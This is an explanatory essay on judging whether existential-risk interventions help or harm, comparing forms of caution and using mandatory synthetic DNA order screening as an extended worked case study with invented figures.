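A grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on existential risk, doubted that anyone could find an action with more than a 60% or 70% chance of improving the long-term future. The grantmaker was speaking personally and warned readers not to rely on the exact figures. They thought it was hard to know whether an action lowers existential risk, though easier than knowing whether it improves the far future in other ways. The fund had also not kept good track of which past grants did harm.

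Making many grants helps if their results are independent. If 100 such grants each have a 60% chance of doing good, there is about a 97% chance that most of them will. But if they all rest on the same belief about how AI will develop, they may succeed or fail together, which would keep the chance that most do good near 60%. The grantmaker also pointed out that one very harmful grant could outweigh all the good ones.

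In June 2026 Elias Schmied published a list of possible harms from AI safety work, such as political polarisation, a false sense of security and faster AI development. It also includes ways that success itself could be harmful, such as if human control would be worse than AI control. The list shows that harms are easy to imagine, but it gives no probabilities, so it does not show that they outweigh the benefits. In a comment on DiGiovanni's summary, Schmied doubted that the dangers of promoting wisdom and cooperation were large enough to cancel the apparent benefits.

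Paul Christiano thinks people worry too much about doing harm. Asked how his research might turn out to have been bad for the world, he listed several ways, including crowding out better researchers and persuading people of something false. But he thinks that, for people making a serious effort to do good, the chance that their work makes no difference usually matters much more than the chance that it does harm. He makes exceptions for seeking political power and undermining other people's plans, and thinks extra caution is reasonable in biosecurity.

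Christiano also said that about half of well-intentioned actions probably make the world worse through unpredictable side effects. If Karnofsky's odds include such side effects, those odds would be close to even for almost any action, and a figure of 51% would be little evidence about AI safety in particular. These side effects resemble Greaves's simple case, so they need not affect what anyone should do.

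Christiano argues that safety work does more good than harm because someone who works on safety adds much more to safety than to AI development as a whole. Suppose a researcher increases the world's safety research by 1% and speeds up AI by 0.001%. The work does more good than harm unless a 1% increase in AI's speed does over 1,000 times as much harm as a 1% increase in safety research does good. A commenter replied that safety researchers may contribute much more than their share to AI's progress if they understand something about its future that most of the field has missed. Christiano's own work on learning from human feedback could be an example.

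## How a cautious strategy should assess an intervention

People who can't be sure whether an intervention lowers or raises existential risk have good reason to be cautious, but cautious people can still disagree about what to do. Some include the possible harms in their estimates and choose the option that is best on average. Others try to avoid the worst outcome, avoid making things worse, or keep the ability to change course.

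### Four kinds of caution

Some biologists hope to make vaccines that spread from animal to animal, so that vaccinating a few bats could protect a whole population and stop its viruses from reaching people. Nobody could recall such a vaccine after releasing it, and it might evolve into something harmful. Suppose a government can release one now, test it on a remote island for ten years first, or do nothing. The table gives invented figures for the existential risk this century in three possible situations.

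| Option | Ordinary virus, vaccine works (70% likely) | Unusually dangerous virus, vaccine works (10%) | Vaccine backfires (20%) | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1% | 4% | 1% | 1.3% |
| Release now | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 0.85% |
| Test first | 0.6% | 3% | 1% | 0.92% |

Someone who minimises the average risk, harms included, would release the vaccine now. The formula a(wd − bh) applies this kind of caution by subtracting the expected harm of a backfire from the expected benefit.

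Someone who wants to avoid the worst outcome would also release the vaccine now, although release is the only step nobody can undo. Extinction is possible whatever the government does, so they would compare the highest risk under each option, which is 2% for releasing, 3% for testing and 4% for doing nothing. But if the unusually dangerous virus were impossible, the highest risk would be 2% with an immediate release and 1% otherwise, and they would refuse to release the vaccine. Because this approach ignores how likely each scenario is, one far-fetched scenario can determine the choice, and whoever chooses the scenarios has a lot of power over the result.

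Someone averse to making things worse compares each option with doing nothing and gives extra weight to harm. Releasing the vaccine has an average benefit of 0.65 percentage points and an average harm of 0.2 points. If harm counts three times as much as benefit, the weighted net benefit of release is only 0.05 points. Testing has a benefit of 0.38 points and no harm, so they would test. If harm counted four times as much, they would rather do nothing than release the vaccine. Extra weight on harm can be a useful correction when the estimates come from an intervention's supporters. But it also treats a death in a pandemic the government caused as worse than a death in one it failed to prevent, even though the person who dies is equally badly off in both cases.

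Someone who wants to keep the ability to reverse course would also test first, and would accept an average risk 0.07 points higher than with an immediate release. The extra risk is worth accepting if the table may have left something out that ten years on an island would reveal. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that an irreversible step should meet a higher standard when better information is coming, even for someone who doesn't mind risk. Boyd and Wilson (2021) point out in *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks* that making a risk as low as is reasonably practical, as governments often aim to do, may not be enough when there are no second chances.

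The case for waiting is clearest when a step would be hard to reverse, its benefits are doubtful and nobody needs it soon. Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues (2024), in *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions*, make this case against deliberately building conscious AI, whose effects are hard to predict and would be hard to undo. The case is much weaker when the opportunity to act may disappear, as it would if the bats' virus reached people in the third year of the trial.

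### The risks of doing nothing

A ban or a delay can create new dangers, just as a new technology can. In *Risk versus Risk* (1995), John Graham and Jonathan Wiener distinguish the "target risk" that a measure is meant to reduce from the "countervailing risks" it creates. When someone takes aspirin, for example, the headache is the target risk, and the stomach bleeding that aspirin can cause is a countervailing risk. Graham and Wiener sort countervailing risks by whether they are the same kind of danger as the target risk and whether they fall on the same people.

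| | Same people | Different people |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of danger | Offset: research meant to prevent a pandemic starts one | Transfer: a weak push moves an asteroid's impact to another country |
| Different kind of danger | Substitution: nuclear explosives stop an asteroid but make war more likely | Transformation: closing a nuclear power station protects its neighbours but leaves people elsewhere cold |

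Graham and Wiener recommend looking for measures that reduce both risks, such as a painkiller that is gentle on the stomach. If there are none, someone has to compare the risks.

Japan's response to the Fukushima accident is a rare case in which researchers have estimated the deaths from a precaution. After the accident in March 2011, Japan gradually shut down all its nuclear power stations and burned more imported fossil fuel instead. Electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions, and people used less heating. In a 2019 paper, the economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that the higher prices caused about 1,280 extra deaths in very cold weather between 2011 and 2014. Their data covered 21 cities with 28% of Japan's population, so the same rate across the whole country would mean about 4,600 deaths. They cite an estimate of 1,232 deaths from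 the evacuation around the plant and a projection of 130 from radiation, and conclude that halting nuclear power killed more people than the accident.

That comparison is a poor test of the decision, because closing the other power stations could only lower the chance of another accident, not save anyone from the one that had already happened. If the closures removed a 1% yearly chance of another accident (an invented figure), that accident would have to kill about 115,000 people for the expected lives saved to match 4,600 deaths over four years. Most estimates of the eventual deaths from Chernobyl are far lower, so the closures may well have done more harm than good even on the right comparison.

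Prices may not have been the main cause, either. Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka found that official campaigns to save electricity after the accident increased deaths, particularly on very hot days, and that most of the fall in electricity use came from appeals rather than higher prices. Neidell and his co-authors may therefore have attributed to higher prices some deaths that the campaigns caused. In either case, the power shortage led to the deaths, but the government could have prevented some of them by subsidising heating. The estimate also leaves out deaths from the extra air pollution, and including them would make halting nuclear power look worse.

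### Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit argument

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley think governments can justify much more protection through ordinary cost-benefit analysis, without special concern for the distant future. They focus on events that would kill at least 5 billion people. They use Toby Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war to calculate that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such an event in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car crash.

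In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley propose a package of measures that includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That cut would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is worth $1.27 trillion. Even if all of it came at the end of the decade and the government discounted it at 7% a year, it would be worth $646 billion today.

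Shulman and Thornley also argue that governments should do roughly as much to reduce risk as this kind of analysis justifies, and no more. A government that put overwhelming weight on future generations would cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would remove it. They think it would gain little extra safety, because the analysis already justifies the most effective measures, and each measure leaves less risk for the next to reduce. Suppose an engineered virus has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it does. The risk of catastrophe is 1%. Safer research that halves the first chance reduces that risk by 0.5 percentage points, but a warning system that then halves the second reduces it by only 0.25 points. Refuges are an exception, because they would save too few people alive today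 for the analysis to justify them. Shulman and Thornley think governments should build them if citizens are willing to pay for them out of concern for the future.

The weak point of the argument is the assumption that the package would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend the figure by saying that, among a large set of possible worlds like ours, the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000. That is a judgement about whether the interventions work, which is the hardest thing to know. On their cautious figures, the package stops being worth its cost if it cuts the risk by less than about 0.06 points. They consider 0.5 points more realistic, which would leave a wide margin. But the good measures in a package can mask a harmful one, so each measure needs its own estimate of benefit and harm.

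### Building protection before danger

Bostrom proposed differential technological development in 2002 as an alternative to halting progress. It means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, so that the protection comes first. In a 2022 paper, Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues include among the protective technologies those that make another technology safer, those that defend people against it, and safer substitutes for it.

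The benefit of an intervention depends on how it changes the time between a danger arriving and the defence against it. If a tool for engineering viruses arrives in 2035 and a defence in 2040, with an existential risk of 0.2% a year in between, the cumulative risk is 1%. Bringing the defence forward by two years, or delaying the tool by two years, reduces it to 0.6%. Bringing both forward by two years doesn't change the risk, because the gap is still five years.

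A policy of developing protective technologies first requires officials to know in advance which technologies protect people, which is difficult. Many researchers expected learning from human feedback to make AI safer, but it also helped set off a commercial race. A missile shield is defensive, but a country that trusts its shield may be more willing to strike first. If officials choose the wrong technologies, the policy will make the danger arrive sooner.

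Better masks, ventilation, and ultraviolet lamps that kill airborne germs are much easier to assess. They would help against almost any respiratory virus, and it is hard to see how anyone could turn them into weapons. Differential development is most useful as a reason to fund such tools, and gives much less guidance about general research in biology or AI. Even a good mask helps only if governments and employers buy it, so procurement delays can erase a lead of several years in the laboratory.

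### An assessment in nine steps

None of the four kinds of caution can make up for bad estimates of an intervention's effects. An assessor can check for the most common mistakes in nine steps:

1. Write down the causal chain from the measure to a lower hazard rate, and mark the links that nobody has tested.
2. Judge the measure as existing institutions would run it, with their usual budgets, delays and loopholes.
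3. Ask who gains from it, and whether they would still support a stricter version.
4. Predict how rivals, users and attackers will respond.
5. Check whether the tool, or the knowledge it produces, could itself do harm.
6. Estimate how long the effect will last and what upkeep it needs.
7. Start with a small trial that people can reverse, where one is possible. (A country that tries out a non-democratic government may find it hard to go back.)
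8. Name in advance the evidence that would end the measure, because supporters can explain away almost any result afterwards.
9. Have outsiders evaluate it, including people who bear the risk and earn nothing from the measure.

### Screening DNA orders

Mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders is a good test case for these steps. Companies make DNA from sequences that customers send them. Companies that screen orders compare each sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is.

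Screening DNA orders can prevent a pandemic only if an attacker needs DNA that somebody else makes. The supplier must check the order, recognise the danger and refuse, and the attacker must then fail to get the DNA elsewhere. Screening does little about states with their own laboratories or about accidents in legitimate research. It also prevents nothing if the attacker lacked the skill to make a virus from the DNA.

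Under voluntary screening, suppliers have failed to recognise and refuse dangerous orders. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) cites a supplier that sold a fragment of smallpox DNA in 2006 without adequately vetting the buyer. In 2023, with the FBI's approval, researchers at MIT sent 38 suppliers disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 filled them. Experts have forecast that screening and safeguards on AI models would together remove most of the biological risk that AI adds, but they assumed the screening would be effective.

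### The rules and the institutions behind them

NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a policy that the United States adopted on November 5, 2026. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers, as well as benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. Suppliers must check their customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must refuse any job that an approved screening system has not authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

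The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will test the screening systems and the suppliers. This improves on the 2024 framework, which relied on suppliers to vouch for themselves. But NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding". *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), relaying a report in *Science*, quotes the Stanford biologist Drew Endy as saying that NIST has a great deal to do in a short time and may not get the money. An assessor should therefore ask what happens if NIST certifies suppliers after checking little more than their paperwork.

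The policy doesn't cover privately funded buyers, and an estimated 25% of research on human pathogens in the United States has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Congress could close this gap by passing the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act. According to AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, the bipartisan bill would cover every company that sells synthetic DNA to American customers and set up audits and adversarial tests.

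Rules elsewhere are mostly weaker. Britain has relied on voluntary guidance, and *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* finds that screening under such arrangements is still highly uneven. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* notes that an international standard, ISO 20688-2, sets requirements for screening but doesn't oblige any country to adopt them. RAND has compared several options for the European Union in a single cost-benefit model.

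### Who gains and who pays

DNA suppliers that already screen would gain from a law that makes their competitors do it too. Gammack, writing as the head of one such company in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, says that screening costs money, delays some orders and sometimes means turning customers away, and that a supplier who skips it may win the sale. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes an increasingly difficult burden for suppliers, because the price of DNA is falling while the number of orders rises. The industry has also tried to shape the rules from the start. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, its first efforts, some 20 years ago, were partly meant to ensure that any government requirements would be well reasoned.

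AI companies also have an interest in mandatory screening, because it would make their own products less dangerous and other companies would pay for it. In June 2026, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who lead OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed an open letter asking Congress to require screening, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*.

None of this counts against screening. Suppliers ask for audits and penalties that would apply to themselves, which is more than AI companies accepted in the White House accord. The danger is that large suppliers will get standards that only they can afford. *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) argues that uniform standards make regulatory capture harder, and that free screening software has made complying much cheaper. It also cites a British analysis that found about £3.50 in security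 benefits for every £1 spent on screening. Franz, Hovde and Weathers all favour a mandate, so an assessor would want to see the assumptions behind that figure.

### How buyers and attackers would respond

*Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* warns that if a country requires only its own suppliers to screen, honest customers may switch to cheaper suppliers abroad. The American policy mostly avoids this problem because it requires buyers to use a certified supplier, wherever that supplier is. The American market is also large enough that foreign suppliers may start screening to keep selling to it. Hopkins thinks this could spread screening faster than diplomacy would.

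An attacker needs only one supplier who doesn't screen. This resembles the unilateralist's curse, except that the careless supplier may be indifferent to the danger. China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, which recommends adding screening to the agenda of US-China talks on AI. Experts quoted by 王 see other gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT fears that an attacker could buy many pieces too short to require screening. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the policy encourages manufacturers to take back older benchtop machines but doesn't require it, and that people can alter DNA without ordering any.

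The share of suppliers that screen can be a misleading guide to how often attackers will fail. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. If exactly 80% do so and their screening is perfect, an attacker who picks one supplier at random has a 20% chance of success. An attacker who knows which suppliers don't screen will almost always succeed. One who doesn't know but can try three suppliers has a 49% chance, unless the first refusal leads to an FBI investigation. For this reason, Monrad and colleagues also want to keep attackers uncertain about which suppliers might let an order through. Reporting suspicious orders may be as important as refusing them.

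Screening could also make other people careless. An AI company might relax its filters against biological misuse because it expects DNA suppliers to stop anyone who gets past them. There is no evidence yet that this has happened, but the possibility is a reason to keep both safeguards.

### Dual use and upkeep

Screening software is hard to use as a weapon, but test results showing which sequences get through would help an attacker, and so would detailed guidance. Suppliers' records are also valuable, because a drug company's orders can reveal what it is working on. Many suppliers promise not to share this information, which makes it harder for them to notice when a customer has split a dangerous order between several companies.

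The software also goes out of date. In October 2025, researchers reported in *Science* that some protein sequences redesigned by AI could evade it in computer tests. Screening companies sent out fixes before the paper appeared. But *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, in the Hindustan Times, argues that somebody has to pay for such updates and check that suppliers install them.

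American policy on screening has been even less stable than the software. The first requirements of the 2024 framework were due to start on April 26, 2025. Nine days later, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed that deadline by 15 months. Although both administrations supported screening, the new policy will not be fully in force until October 2027, three and a half years after the original framework. A future president could revise it again. A law would last longer, but it would be harder to correct if it were badly designed.

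### Trials, failure and outside checks

Regulators can test much of the system on a small scale. For example, NIST could send disguised orders to a random half of the suppliers that apply for certification, tell them what they missed, and later compare how the two halves do on new orders. It could also try different limits on the length of sequences and measure how many legitimate orders each one delays. Such trials are cheap and reversible, and regulators can learn from them without waiting for an attack.

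A few years without an engineered pandemic would not show that a rule works, so supporters need another measure of success. Besides their goal for coverage, Monrad and colleagues want 90% of suppliers to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests by 2030, while DNA remains cheap and easy for legitimate customers to buy. A regulator could also define failure. For instance, if half of the certified suppliers were still filling disguised orders in 2030, the money might do more good in vaccine research and hospital preparation, which Gronvall wants to fund in any case.

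Boyd and Wilson recommend having independent experts look for weaknesses in a government's plans. They think this might have revealed that New Zealand had prepared for an influenza pandemic but not a coronavirus one. They also object to New Zealand keeping its national risk register secret, though they accept that governments may have to withhold the most sensitive parts. With DNA screening, evaluators could publish the overall failure rate but report each supplier's failures only to that supplier and NIST. Citizens' assemblies of the kind Cremer and Kemp propose could judge how much delay and surveillance the protection is worth, since members wouldn't need to see the sequences.

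### A worked calculation

Suppose Congress is considering a law that requires every company selling DNA to Americans to screen its orders. We compare the law with the policy in place in November 2026, rather than with having no rules at all. All the inputs below are invented.

| Input | Value | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of adoption (a) | 50% | Both parties have supporters, but Congress is slow |
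| Chance that it works (w) | 60% | NIST gets enough money to test suppliers properly |
| Benefit if it works (d) | 0.05 points | Engineered pandemics pose a 1% existential risk this century, a quarter of it from attackers who would order DNA, and the law stops a fifth of them |
| Chance of a backfire (b) | 5% | Other companies drop safeguards because they trust the screening |
| Harm if it backfires (h) | 0.05 points | As large as the benefit |

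The net reduction is 0.5 × (0.6 × 0.05 − 0.05 × 0.05), or about 0.014 points. Changing one input at a time gives the following results.

| Change | Net reduction in risk |
|---|---|
| Chance of adoption falls to 10% | 0.003 points |
| Chance that it works falls to 20% | 0.004 points |
| Chance of a backfire rises to 40% | 0.005 points |
| A backfire does twenty times as much harm | −0.010 points |
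| The law stops only 1% of the attackers who would order DNA, instead of 20% | −0.0005 points |

Only the last two changes make the law a bad idea. The larger harm would require screening to double the risk from engineered pandemics, which is hard to imagine. It is much more plausible that nearly every capable attacker would find another source of DNA. Whether the law is a good idea therefore depends mainly on d, and an agreement with China or a scheme to buy back old machines could matter more than a stricter standard for American suppliers who already screen.

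The cost of screening hardly affects whether it is worthwhile. The original inputs imply that the law, if Congress adopted it, would save an average of about 935 American lives a year, worth over $9 billion at $10 million each. Even if the law cost suppliers $100 million a year, which is also an invented figure, the benefits would be more than 90 times the cost. The British analysis found a ratio of only 3.5, so the assumed 1% risk may be much too high, but screening would still be worth paying for at that ratio.

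On the original inputs, someone who weighs harm three times as heavily as benefit would support the law. So would someone who wants to be able to reverse course, because Congress can repeal it. Someone who looks only at the worst outcome would oppose it, because a backfire would raise the risk from engineered pandemics from 1% to 1.05%. Under this worst-case rule, a 5% chance of a small harm is enough to reject a law that can be repealed, even though the same rule favoured releasing a vaccine irreversibly.
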